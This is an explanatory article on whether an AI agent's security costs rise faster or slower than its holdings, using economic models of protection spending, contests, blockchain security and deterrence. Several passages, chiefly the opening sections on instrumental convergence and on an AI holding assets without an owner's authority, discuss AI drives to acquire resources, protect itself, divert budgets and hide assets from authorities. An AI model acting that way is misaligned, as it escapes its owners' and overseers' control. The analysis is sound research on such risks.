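# Whether security costs grow faster or slower than an AI agent's holdings

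## What does it mean for security costs to grow faster or slower than holdings?

An AI agent is a software system that works toward a goal over many steps with little human direction. Some agents control assets, such as a bank balance, a cryptocurrency wallet or rented computing time, and have to stop others from taking them. The cost of this security may rise more slowly than the value of the assets, at the same rate, or faster. If it rises more slowly, large holders pay less to guard each dollar than small holders do. If it rises faster, large holders pay more per dollar, and holdings can reach a size at which another dollar costs more to keep than it brings in.

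### The argument that almost any goal favours more resources

How security costs change with an agent's holdings bears on one of the older arguments about AI risk. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including acquiring resources and protecting themselves, unless something explicitly counteracts them. The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later explained that this harmless-looking goal gives the robot reason to seek computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. The robot also has reason to harden its hardware, store its data in several places and defend itself against intrusion and deception. Everything it acquires to win at chess adds to what it has to protect.

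The instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns a "singleton", an AI so far ahead that it faces no significant rival. Its cost of acquiring more resources would keep falling as technology matured, and it could spend any surplus on backup systems and perimeter defences, perhaps indefinitely, even at steeply declining returns. Bostrom was more cautious about agents that cannot acquire resources cheaply and agents that compete with others of similar power. Either kind may find that investing in further resources is not worthwhile, and both descriptions fit the AI agents of 2026.

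Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a precise version of the claim that having more is never worse. They hold an agent's goal, history and environment fixed and give it new options, while every old option keeps its value and stays available at no extra cost. The best result the agent can expect then cannot fall, because it can ignore the new options. Real acquisition may break that condition, because it takes time, can change the environment, and can provoke responses that reduce the value of what the agent has gained. For example, an agent that doubles its money cannot simply ignore the new money, which may attract thieves who take the original money too.

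*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish it in a strong enough form. Even if we set that objection aside, an agent has less reason to acquire more resources wherever an added unit costs more to keep than it yields.

### What an AI holds, and on whose authority

An AI system's holdings are the money, compute and infrastructure it controls, whoever legally owns them. Control means the system can spend, use or move an asset without a human approving each step. Compute means processing capacity, whether chips or rented time on someone else's chips. Infrastructure means the servers, data centres, power supplies and network connections that compute depends on.

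The definition is based on control because today's AI systems own nothing. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that reviews the law there, noted in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI has no legal personality. Its list of what legal personality usually includes, quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025), begins with the ability to own property. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce started from the same premise in its July 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, responsibility has to fall on natural or legal persons. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have denied AI legal personality by statute, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill in Ohio would go beyond ownership and bar AI systems from managing bank accounts, according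 to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

When an agent runs a trading account, a person or firm owns the account, and the agent controls it through passwords, keys and permissions. That control can still be strong. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that the distinction between managing another's property and holding one's own can quickly disappear in practice.

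An AI agent's security costs depend a good deal on whether it acts with its owner's authority. Suppose a company gives an agent a purchasing budget and a cloud account. If a thief drains the budget, the company can ask its bank to reverse the payment, report the theft, claim on its insurance and sue. Much of what protects the agent's holdings already exists, and other people pay for most of it. The company also has the duties of ownership, such as filing accounts and answering regulators, and it can take the assets back at any time.

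An AI that holds assets without an owner's authority has none of this help. It may have diverted part of a budget, or it may have no owner at all. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that earns enough money to pay its own server costs and keep running indefinitely. There would be no responsible person to find if the system caused harm, and likewise nobody to go to court on its behalf if it were robbed. Such a system also can't easily form a legal entity. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) concludes that an "orphan" AI could not establish a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee its management, though it might in theory create a partnership or limited liability company with no members. An AI in this position has to guard its assets alone and also hide them, because the authorities who would help an ordinary owner have good reason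 to seize them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. No legislature has created one, but it would narrow the gap between the two situations by giving AI-run holdings the ordinary protection of the courts while leaving day-to-day control with the AI.

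### What counts as security cost

Security cost has three parts: protection, residual loss and scrutiny.

Protection is whatever the holder or its owner spends to make loss less likely or less severe. It includes access controls, monitoring, backup copies, spare capacity, audits, and the computing time an agent uses to check its own and others' work.

Residual loss is the loss a holder can still expect after paying for protection. An agent with $10 million and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing all of it has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, even in years when it loses nothing. Leaving residual loss out of security costs would make a careless holder's costs look low. If the chance of loss stays at 1 percent as holdings grow, residual loss grows in proportion to them. It grows faster if larger holdings attract more determined attackers, and more slowly if a large holder can divide its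 assets so that no single breach reaches them all.

Scrutiny costs come from attracting official attention and responding to it. An authorised holder mostly faces paperwork, audits and delay, while an unauthorised one has to pay for concealment and risks losing everything if it is discovered. These costs also tend to rise in steps, because many reporting duties begin when holdings reach a set size.

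Reducing one of the three parts can increase another. More spending on protection should reduce residual loss, while avoiding scrutiny, for example by spreading money over many small accounts, may make the money harder to protect. Whether size is an advantage therefore depends on the total of all three.

The size of each part depends on who is attacking. Thieves go for what they can sell or use, so transferable money is a different target from a data centre. Rival AIs are potential attackers because they have the same reasons to acquire resources. Omohundro expected such systems to take what others have by trade, manipulation, theft or domination, depending on the circumstances. States can freeze and confiscate assets, and Arbel and colleagues think the law should be able to confiscate an AI's own assets and funds as a sanction the AI would have reason to avoid.

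Insiders, meaning people or AI agents with legitimate access, are harder to keep out because the work depends on them. In an A-corp, a secure digital certificate would authorise every legally effective act, including disposing of assets. An AI manager would hold the certificate and delegate limited permissions to other AIs. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to audit, monitor and test those subordinates constantly, because one bad appointment could hand the corporation's property to an AI with different goals. This checking is a security cost that grows with the number of agents that need access.

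### Elasticity, average cost and marginal cost

Cost elasticity is the percentage rise in security cost when holdings rise by one percent. Cost grows more slowly than holdings if elasticity is below 1 (an economy of scale) and faster if it is above 1 (a diseconomy of scale). When holdings rise tenfold, cost rises about 5-fold at an elasticity of 0.7, 10-fold at 1 and about 20-fold at 1.3. The gap widens quickly with further growth. The table below starts each case from the same invented figure of $20,000 a year to secure $1 million.

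| Cost elasticity | Yearly cost at $10 million | Yearly cost at $100 million | Average cost per dollar at $100 million | Marginal cost per dollar at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $100,000 | $500,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.35 cents |
| 1 | $200,000 | $2 million | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 1.3 | $400,000 | $8 million | 8 cents | 10.4 cents |

Average cost is total security cost divided by holdings. Marginal cost is the cost of securing one more dollar. Elasticity is marginal cost divided by average cost. At an elasticity of 0.7, each new dollar costs 30 percent less to secure than the average dollar, and at 1.3 it costs 30 percent more.

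Security can therefore have an economy of scale even when the total bill rises. At an elasticity of 0.7, the yearly bill rises from $20,000 to $100,000 when holdings grow from $1 million to $10 million, but the cost per dollar held falls from 2 cents to 1 cent. Fixed costs often produce this pattern. For example, a security review of an agent's software may cost $50,000 whether the agent controls $1 million or $10 million.

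Whether an agent should grow depends on marginal cost. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", under which a system gains by shifting resources among its parts until another unit would contribute equally in each. The same logic applies to total holdings, so another dollar is worth acquiring only if it brings in more than it costs to obtain and keep. Suppose every dollar an agent holds earns 5 cents a year and the elasticity is 1.3, as in one of the table's cases. Marginal cost then reaches 5 cents at holdings of about $9 million, while average cost reaches it at about $21 million. Between those two sizes, the agent still makes a profit overall but would make a larger one by holding less.

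The point at which growth stops depends on the starting level of security costs as well as their elasticity. If securing the first million cost a hundredth of a cent per dollar instead of 2 cents, growth would not stop until holdings passed $400 trillion, even with the same elasticity of 1.3. An elasticity above 1 limits growth in practice only if security is already a noticeable expense or becomes one at a size an AI could plausibly reach.

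The elasticity can also change as holdings grow, because the parts of security cost can grow at different rates. Suppose that protection makes up 50 percent of the cost at first and has an elasticity of 0.7, residual loss makes up 30 percent with an elasticity of 1, and scrutiny makes up 20 percent with an elasticity of 1.3. The overall elasticity is the average of the three, weighted by their shares, so it starts at 0.91. After holdings grow tenfold, the cost per dollar held is about 5 percent lower than at the start. After they grow hundredfold, it is about 22 percent higher than at the start, and the overall elasticity has risen to 1.16 because scrutiny now makes up almost two thirds of the total. The cost per dollar can therefore fall for a long while and then rise, even though the elasticity of each part stays the same.

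### Evidence in place of a measurement

No study has measured the cost elasticity for an AI agent. That would require records of security spending and losses from many agents with holdings of very different sizes, over a period long enough to include rare large losses. Few agents have controlled large sums for long, and their owners have little reason to publish what they spend on security or how often it fails.

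Any estimate has to draw on evidence from elsewhere. Economic models of how much an owner should spend on protection give definite elasticities, but these depend on assumptions about how attackers respond to defences. The economics of deterrence examines how the prospect of punishment can keep attackers away at less cost than a barrier for every asset. Deterrence offers more protection to an AI whose owner can go to court than to one in hiding. Data on firms of different sizes show actual spending and losses, but these firms employ people, and an AI that runs as many copies of one model may have quite different insider problems. Laws and regulations specify the sizes at which some duties begin.

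The 2025 and 2026 incidents involving AI agents are the most directly relevant evidence. They can show how attackers got in and what they took. They are much less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed, because nobody has a count of the agents that held assets over the same period and lost nothing.

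## How much should an owner spend on protection as holdings grow?

Protection spending is easiest to analyse when attackers try equally hard whatever the size of the holdings. Too little protection leaves the owner exposed to large losses, but past a certain point another dollar of protection prevents less than a dollar of loss. Comparing the best level of spending for small and large holdings shows how fast protection costs grow with holdings when attackers' effort stays the same.

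### The Gordon-Loeb model

Most economic work on this trade-off builds on a model from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). The model describes a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, but Gordon and Loeb noted that it could also offer insight into protecting other assets. In *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, Kanai and Matsuura (2026) still describe the model as a standard reference in the field.

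The owner stands to lose an amount L, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. Without further protection, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z dollars on protection lowers that probability to

v / (az + 1)^b

where a and b measure how effective the spending is. Suppose that v = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.001 per dollar. An attack on an unprotected owner is then certain to succeed. Spending $1,000 halves the chance of success, $9,000 cuts it to a tenth and $99,000 cuts it to a hundredth.

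The owner wants the lowest possible total of expected loss and spending:

vL / (az + 1)^b + z

This total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, abvL / (az + 1)^(b+1) = 1. Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z = [(abvL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1] / a

When b = 1, this simplifies to

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

Apart from the small constant, spending grows as the square root of L, so the cost elasticity is about 0.5. At the best level of spending, residual loss is √(vL/a), which also grows as the square root of L and exceeds the spending by only 1/a, or $1,000 in the example. Higher values of b strengthen the economy of scale, because the elasticity for large holdings is 1/(b+1), or 1/3 when b = 2.

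For very small holdings, where avL is 1 or less, the best level of spending is zero. In the example, an owner with $1,000 or less at stake should buy no protection. Above $1,000, spending at first grows faster than holdings. The two grow at the same rate when $4,000 is at stake, and above that spending grows more slowly.

Gordon and Loeb also analysed a second formula for the breach probability, v^(az+1), which gives an even stronger economy of scale. With v = 0.5 and a = 0.001, each additional $1,000 spent halves the chance of a breach. The best amount to spend is then about $8,400 with $1 million at stake and $15,100 with $100 million, and the residual loss is about $1,400 in both cases. Protection becomes extremely expensive under this formula when v is close to 1, and Gordon and Loeb concluded that some highly vulnerable assets are not worth defending.

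When b = 1, the cost of protection still grows as the square root of L if the protection lasts for more than one period. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, treat protection as a stock of software, equipment and skills that wears out. Each dollar of this stock costs its owner the yearly return the money could have earned elsewhere, plus yearly wear. If these total 30 cents, $1 million at stake each year justifies a stock of about $57,000. That stock costs about $17,000 a year, compared with about $31,000 for protection that must be bought again every year.

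Real spending also rises in steps. Kanai and Matsuura adapted the model to a planned Japanese scheme that will rate firms' security at three, four or five stars, so a firm chooses among a few levels of spending. An owner with the same kind of choice would spend a fixed amount over a range of holdings, then jump to the next level. For such an owner, elasticity is informative only over ranges of holdings that include several jumps.

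### The 37 percent limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their formulas, the best level of spending is always below 1/e (about 37 percent) of the loss the owner would expect without protection, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The limit applies to an owner who already has basic security and so faces no new fixed costs. The best level is often far lower. When b = 1, the share in the example peaks at 25 percent with $4,000 at stake and falls to 3 percent by $1 million.

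Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the limit to a much wider class of formulas, in which each further dollar reduces the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. Independent protections fit this pattern when the owner buys the most cost-effective ones first. An attacker's chance of getting past two independent barriers is the product of the chances of getting past each one, so each barrier reduces the breach probability by a fixed percentage, and the later barriers give a smaller percentage reduction per dollar.

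The proof uses Lelarge's condition, which means that the logarithm of expected loss, plotted against spending, never dips below its tangent at the best level of spending. Let u be the ratio of that level to the residual loss. The tangent rises by u between that level and zero spending, so the unprotected loss is at least e^u times the residual loss. The best level of spending is therefore at most u/e^u of the unprotected loss, and u/e^u is never greater than 1/e.

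The limit may not hold when the condition isn't met. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that a finite amount of spending can remove completely. The best spending level can then approach 50 percent of the expected loss, or nearly 100 percent if one technical smoothness requirement is dropped. In the most extreme cases, each dollar buys almost the same reduction in risk until the threat is gone, so the owner has little reason to stop early. Willemson credits Hausken with the first exceptions to the limit, which used curves of other shapes.

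Harm to other people can also justify spending above the limit. An owner's private calculation ignores this harm, as Krutilla and colleagues explain in their review of the literature. If the harm is more than about 1.72 times the owner's own expected loss, the ceiling on the socially best level of spending is higher than that entire loss. Attackers who adjust their effort to the prize are another reason to spend more. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) found that the best defence against them generally costs substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model suggests.

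With a fixed threat, however, spending cannot outgrow holdings forever, whichever formula is used. Protection can't prevent more than the whole expected loss, so it never makes sense to spend more than that. If the expected loss is a constant share of holdings, the elasticity of spending can exceed 1 for a while but has to come back down.

The formulas are assumptions. Hajizada, Adams and Moore (2024), in *Construction and Analysis of a Large-Scale Firm-Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset*, note that only limited evidence links firms' security investment to changes in their risk of attack, so the dollar amounts in these examples are illustrative. The growth rates are more robust, because changing *a* alters the cost at every size but not the rate at which the cost of protecting large holdings grows.

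### Three ways to hold $100 million

How an owner arranges the holdings can matter as much as how effective each dollar of protection is. To see this, take v = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.001 again. Assume also that an attack comes every year and takes everything it reaches, so L equals the amount held.

If all the money sits in one store, such as a wallet with a single key, the square-root formula applies directly. For $1 million, avL is 1,000 and its square root is 31.6, so the best level of spending is (31.6 − 1) / 0.001, or about $31,000. For $100 million, avL is 100,000 and its square root is 316, which gives about $315,000. Spending grows only about 10 times when holdings grow 100 times, because improving the one barrier protects every dollar behind it.

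Suppose the owner instead divides the $100 million into 100 compartments of $1 million each, separated so that a breach of one does not expose the others. Each compartment justifies about $31,000 of protection, the same as a single store of $1 million, for a total of about $3.1 million. If the owner grows by adding compartments of the same size, spending rises in proportion to holdings.

The third arrangement has 100 components, any one of which exposes the full $100 million. An example would be 100 AI agents that all have unrestricted access to the same account. While the breach probabilities are small, the chance that at least one component fails is close to their sum. If the owner spends z on each component, the total to minimise is therefore

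100 × L / (az + 1) + 100z

The factor of 100 multiplies both terms, so it does not affect the best value of z. Each component needs as much protection as a single store holding the whole $100 million, which is about $315,000, so the total is about $31.5 million. If the number of components grows in proportion to holdings, total spending grows as holdings to the power of 1.5, because spending per component also grows, as the square root of holdings.

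| Arrangement of $100 million | Spending on each part | Total spending | How spending grows with holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | $315,000 | $315,000 | Power of 0.5 |
| 100 separate compartments | $31,000 | $3.1 million | In proportion |
| 100 components, each exposing everything | $315,000 | $31.5 million | Power of 1.5 |

The best level of spending grows as holdings to the power of 1.5 only while the summed breach probabilities stay well below one. At $100 million the sum is already 0.32, so simple addition noticeably overstates the risk because it counts the same loss twice when two components fail together. An exact calculation puts the best level of spending at about $26 million instead of $31.5 million. At about $370 million, with 370 components, spending and residual loss together equal the entire holdings even under the best possible protection. An owner gains nothing by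 growing beyond that size without changing the arrangement.

The proportional cost of compartments also assumes that every compartment faces its own attack each year. If only one attack comes each year and strikes a compartment at random, the expected loss in each compartment before any protection is $10,000 instead of $1 million. Total spending then falls to about $216,000, which is less than for the single store. The cost of compartments therefore depends on whether dividing the holdings multiplies the attacks. Automated attacks that try every account they can find are closer to one attack per compartment, while a thief with time for only one target is closer to one attack in total.

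The owner can also vary the number of compartments. Ten compartments of $10 million each would need about $990,000 in total, between the totals for one store and for 100 compartments. If the number of compartments stays fixed and each one grows, total spending again grows with the square root of holdings. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recommends valuing each segment of a firm's information separately. In its worked example, a fictional manufacturer sorts its databases into 20 groups and finds that the best budget differs from group to group.

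When every compartment faces its own attack, dividing the holdings costs more on average but makes a total loss much less likely. The single store costs about $630,000 a year in protection and expected losses, compared with $6.2 million for the 100 compartments. The single store also has a 0.3 percent chance each year of losing everything. The owner of the compartments should expect to lose about three of them a year but has almost no chance of losing them all.

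Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral owner, one who cares only about the average outcome, and say their model is not intended for catastrophic losses. An AI system that could not recover from losing everything might reasonably pay more for compartments. Its security costs would then grow faster than the square root of its holdings, even though a cheaper arrangement was available.

### Protection when an AI system is widely deployed

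Gordon and Loeb treat the owner's initial vulnerability as given. In Choi's model (*The Security Cost of Intelligence*, 2026), both the chance and the cost of a breach instead depend on how a firm uses AI. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider deployment adds agents, connections and automated workflows, which increases the attack surface, the set of points where an outsider could enter or influence the system.

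Write D for the extent of deployment, c for the AI's capability, s for the severity of losses and x for spending on defence. Choi measures all of these on abstract scales, not in dollars. The probability of a breach is D / (D + x), and a breach causes damage of s × D × c. The firm therefore wants to minimise

[D / (D + x)] × sDc + x

The same reasoning as before gives the best level of defence:

x = D × (√(sc) − 1)

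If severity times capability is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on defence. If the product is 4, the firm should spend one unit on defence for each unit of deployment, which leaves a breach probability of one half. Doubling deployment then doubles both defence spending and residual loss, while the breach probability stays the same.

Defence grows in proportion to deployment because deploying more puts more at stake and also widens the attack surface, which makes a given amount of defence less effective. If the attack surface were fixed, defence would grow only with the square root of deployment, much as in Gordon and Loeb's model.

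Under the formula, the cost of defence also depends on how an AI's holdings grow. If a firm puts more assets under AI control by deploying more agents, the cost rises in proportion. But if it gives the same deployment control of more valuable assets, so that severity rises, the cost eventually grows only as the square root of their value. This closely resembles the difference between adding compartments and enlarging a single store.

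Choi also considers an attack surface that grows faster than deployment, for example because each new connection is harder to defend than the last. The best level of defence then no longer holds the breach probability steady. If the attack surface grows as the square of deployment, residual loss grows as deployment to the power of 1.5, the same rate as for components that each expose everything. This too holds only while the breach probability stays below one.

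A firm that takes these costs into account may respond to better AI by deploying less of it, a result that Choi calls the deployment paradox. Greater capability makes each unit of deployment more productive, but it also raises the damage from a breach and the amount worth spending on defence. If r stands for how well the firm's organisation is prepared to use AI, and severity times capability is above 1, the best extent of deployment is

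D = c + r + 1 − 2√(sc)

The first term rises steadily with capability. The last term, the security burden, rises steeply at first and then more slowly. When severity is above 1, extra capability therefore lowers the best extent of deployment until capability equals severity, and then raises it.

Choi illustrates the effect with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, scaled so that the global average equals a severity of 1. Healthcare, where breaches cost about twice the average, has a severity of 2. With r also set at 2, the best level of deployment in healthcare falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to 1.68 at a capability of 5. Retail has a severity of only 0.71, and its best level of deployment rises throughout. Choi uses these numbers to show how the model works, not to estimate what firms in those industries do.

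A firm can also be better off keeping an older system after the paradox has ended. In the financial services illustration, where severity is 1.25, deployment is already rising with capability when capability reaches 2. But the firm is worth 1.69 with a system of capability 2 and 1.76 with one of capability 0.5, so it would rationally refuse the upgrade unless it could first reduce the damage a breach would cause.

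The paradox depends on a more capable AI receiving wider authority, meaning access to more data, connections to more of the firm's work and more power to act without approval. Choi assumes that authority rises in step with capability, but limits the claim to firms whose controls have not kept up with their AI systems. A firm can keep authority from rising with capability by giving each system only the access its task requires. Capability then no longer adds to the damage from a breach, and better AI always justifies at least as much deployment as before.

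Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. This is consistent with weak controls, but it does not show that the most capable agents receive the widest authority. According to Choi, no dataset records how the authority firms give AI systems varies with the systems' capability.

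## Must defence keep pace with the size of the prize?

In the Gordon-Loeb model, attackers try equally hard however much they stand to gain. Real thieves can choose their targets, and a larger prize justifies more effort. The owner of a growing fortune must therefore guard more money against stronger attacks. How fast security costs rise depends on whether the owner must match the attackers' effort or can discourage it more cheaply.

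### A contest over the holdings

In the simplest model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose an owner holds V dollars and spends y dollars on defence, while an attacker spends x dollars trying to take everything. The attack succeeds with probability x / (x + y). The attacker wants the highest possible value of

Vx / (x + y) − x

and the owner wants the lowest possible value of

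Vx / (x + y) + y

The attacker should stop spending when the last dollar adds one dollar of expected takings, which happens when Vy / (x + y)² = 1. The owner should stop when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, which happens when Vx / (x + y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if x = y. Each then becomes V / (4x) = 1, so each side spends a quarter of the prize.

An owner with $1 million therefore spends $250,000 on defence and still loses everything half the time. The expected loss of $500,000 brings the total security cost to $750,000. With $100 million at stake, the total is $75 million. The cost elasticity is exactly 1, compared with about 0.5 for a single store facing a fixed threat.

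A dollar of defence often achieves more than a dollar of attack. If it achieves ten times as much, the attack succeeds with probability x / (x + 10y), where x is the attacker's spending and y is the owner's. Each side then spends about 8 percent of the prize, and the attack succeeds one time in 11. The owner's total cost, counting both security spending and expected losses, falls from three quarters of holdings, which few owners could afford, to 17 percent. That percentage is the same for small and large owners. Better defences therefore make security cheaper, but its cost still grows in proportion to holdings, with an elasticity of one.

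The owner can do better still by installing defences first, where attackers can see them. The attacker's first dollar then brings in an expected V / (10y) dollars. Once the owner has spent a tenth of the prize, that first dollar returns no more than it cost, so nobody attacks. The owner now loses nothing to attacks and spends 10 percent of holdings on defence, but that cost still grows in proportion to holdings.

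A larger prize may also attract more attackers. When every dollar of effort counts equally, the owner's total cost is 75 percent of holdings with one attacker and 99 percent with nine. If each attacker must pay a fixed sum to take part, more will find it worthwhile as the prize grows, and the owner's costs will rise slightly faster than holdings.

### The paradox of power

Both sides in this contest can spend as much as they like. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) instead gave each side limited resources to divide between producing things and fighting over what the two sides produce. Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often narrows the gap with the richer one, because it usually gains more from fighting than from producing.

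In a simple version of the model, every dollar not spent on fighting goes into a common pool, which the two sides divide in proportion to what each spent on fighting. If the richer side has $80 million and the poorer side $40 million, each does best by spending $30 million on fighting. That is three quarters of the poorer side's resources but three eighths of the richer side's. They split the remaining $60 million equally, so the richer side ends up with no more than the poorer side.

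The paradox weakens when the gap is very large, because once the richer side has more than three times as much, the poorer side is already spending everything it has on fighting. Against an attacker with $1 million, a holder of $99 million does best by spending $9 million on defence, and a holder of about $10 billion by spending $99 million. The second holder has about 100 times as much but spends only 11 times as much on defence, which is close to the square-root growth of the Gordon-Loeb model. Hirshleifer also found that the rich tend to pull further ahead when a small advantage in effort usually decides the outcome.

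An AI system's security costs should therefore keep pace with its holdings only while potential attackers can afford to spend more as the prize grows. Once its holdings outgrow every attacker's means, security again costs less per dollar held as the holdings grow. That point is very high because states and large criminal groups can spend so much, and smaller attackers may be able to raise it by using the prospect of a bigger prize to borrow money or recruit help.

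### Budish's three equations

Cryptocurrency is the clearest case of security costs that must grow with the prize. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) analyses the cost of securing a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that anonymous computers maintain without a bank or government in charge. Bitcoin pays the operators of these computers, known as miners, for each block of transactions they add. Anyone can start or stop mining.

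The record is vulnerable to anyone who controls most of the computing power. Such an attacker could pay for something in bitcoin, wait for delivery, and then keep both the goods and the money by replacing the recent part of the record with a version in which the payment never happened.

Budish's first equation describes free entry. Let N be the amount of computing power, c the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and p the payment per block. Miners join as long as there is a profit to be made, until

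Nc = p

The second equation states the condition for an attack to be unprofitable. An attacker needs A times as much power as the honest miners, where A is more than 1, for a time t measured in blocks. If a successful attack would bring in V, the system is safe only when

A × Nc × t > V

Since Nc appears in both, Budish could combine them into a third:

p > V / (A × t)

The payment to miners must therefore rise in proportion to the value of an attack. If an attack becomes 1,000 times more valuable, security must cost 1,000 times more.

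In Budish's main example, the attacker reverses an hour of transactions, and sellers wait an hour before releasing the goods. The cheapest attack uses 59 percent of all computing power and costs as much as the honest miners spend on 20 blocks. Miners must therefore receive at least 5 percent of the value of an attack for every block. Protecting against a $1 billion attack costs $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year, since a new block arrives about every ten minutes. Protecting against a $40 billion attack would cost as much a year as the world produced in 2023.

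The cost is so high because an attack takes only a few hours, while the honest computing power has to run all year to make an attack unprofitable at any moment. Longer waiting periods reduce the cost because they force the attacker to keep going for longer. If the two hours in the example became a week, protection against a $1 billion attack would cost $48 billion a year, which is far less but still proportional to the prize.

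In these equations, V is what someone could gain by attacking the whole system, which may have little to do with any one user's balance. An AI agent with $1 million in bitcoin pays only a tiny share of the miners' income. Budish's result describes the agent's own costs more closely if the agent must guard its assets alone, with nobody to call for help and a defence that works only while the agent keeps paying for it.

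### Police, courts and attackers with something to lose

Budish compares a blockchain to a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door. Someone robbing an ordinary bank has to get past the guards, then deal with police reinforcements, and then risk prison. So the guards alone don't have to make robbing the vault unprofitable.

Police and courts have economies of scale for two reasons. One police force can cover many banks, as long as robbers do not attack them all at once. A court can also deter many crimes that it never has to try, because the threat of punishment is enough. If F is the fixed cost of police and courts, c is now the cost of guards per dollar of transactions, and H is the value of honest transactions, the cost of security per dollar is

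F / H + c

The first term shrinks as transactions grow. Budish estimates that the United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts, and that its financial industry adds about $800 billion of value. Even if both sums paid entirely for trust, they would total at most about 0.1 percent of the value of financial transactions.

An individual owner with legal backing saves more, because taxpayers cover most of F. Automated attacks could weaken this protection for everyone, since a program can attack thousands of targets at once and police can investigate only a few at a time.

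A blockchain also becomes cheaper to secure if attackers lose their equipment. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that have few other uses, so an attacker who owned such chips and destroyed confidence in bitcoin would lose their full value as well as the running cost of the attack. Budish estimates that this would make security about 2,500 times cheaper.

| Value of a successful attack | Yearly security cost if attackers keep their equipment | Yearly security cost if they lose it |
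|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.6 billion | About $1 million |
| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion | About $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $263 trillion | About $105 billion |

Even so, the cost in the last column grows in proportion to the prize. The saving also depends on how the attacker loses the equipment. A collapse in the currency would ruin honest users too, and would invite sabotage by people who had bet on a fall in its price. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, requires participants to lock up a deposit, which the system can confiscate if they cheat. Budish reports that confiscation can work against an attacker with less than two thirds of all deposits, if the network is reliable enough, but a larger attacker can withdraw its deposit before the penalty takes effect. Courts could punish such an attacker, but relying on them would sacrifice much of the independence the blockchain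 was built for.

### How large a prize can punishment deter?

Deterrence has a limit because punishment does. Budish, drawing on Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, puts the maximum at the value of the offender's life and assets. Suppose a thief has a probability q of being caught, would suffer a punishment equivalent to losing P dollars, and must spend B dollars to get past the owner's barriers. The theft is not worth attempting as long as

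B + qP > V

If q is 20 percent and the worst possible punishment is as bad as losing $5 million, the threat alone protects anything worth less than $1 million. To protect $2 million, the owner also needs barriers that would cost the thief $1 million to overcome. For $10 million the figure is $9 million, and for $100 million it is $99 million.

Just above the limit, the barriers have to grow faster than the holdings. If holdings rise fivefold, from $2 million to $10 million, the cost the barriers impose on a thief must rise ninefold. For much larger holdings, the punishment hardly matters, and this cost has to grow almost in proportion to the holdings. An owner's security costs could therefore stay low for a long time and then climb steeply. The limit would be higher if police investigated large thefts more thoroughly, because q would then rise with the size of the prize.

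Penalties may do less to deter AI attackers. An AI agent that owns nothing has no assets to lose, so any penalty has to fall on whoever runs it, if anyone can find them. Even an AI that owns property, as in the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, might risk a penalty if it expected to gain more than it owned.

### When both sides invest more

In the contest model, if the attacker and defender both double their effort, the increases cancel out. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argued that in many conflicts they do not. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the half-length wall. The paper concluded that growing investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

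Their model of software attacks shows why. Imagine a program with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender independently finds D of them at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the defender misses a share (N − D) / N of them. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of usable flaws is

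A × (N − D) / N

The table below applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws, with both sides searching equally hard.

| Flaws found by each side | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent | 9 |
| 50 | 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 | 10 percent | 9 |
| 99 | 1 percent | About 1 |
| 100 | None | None |

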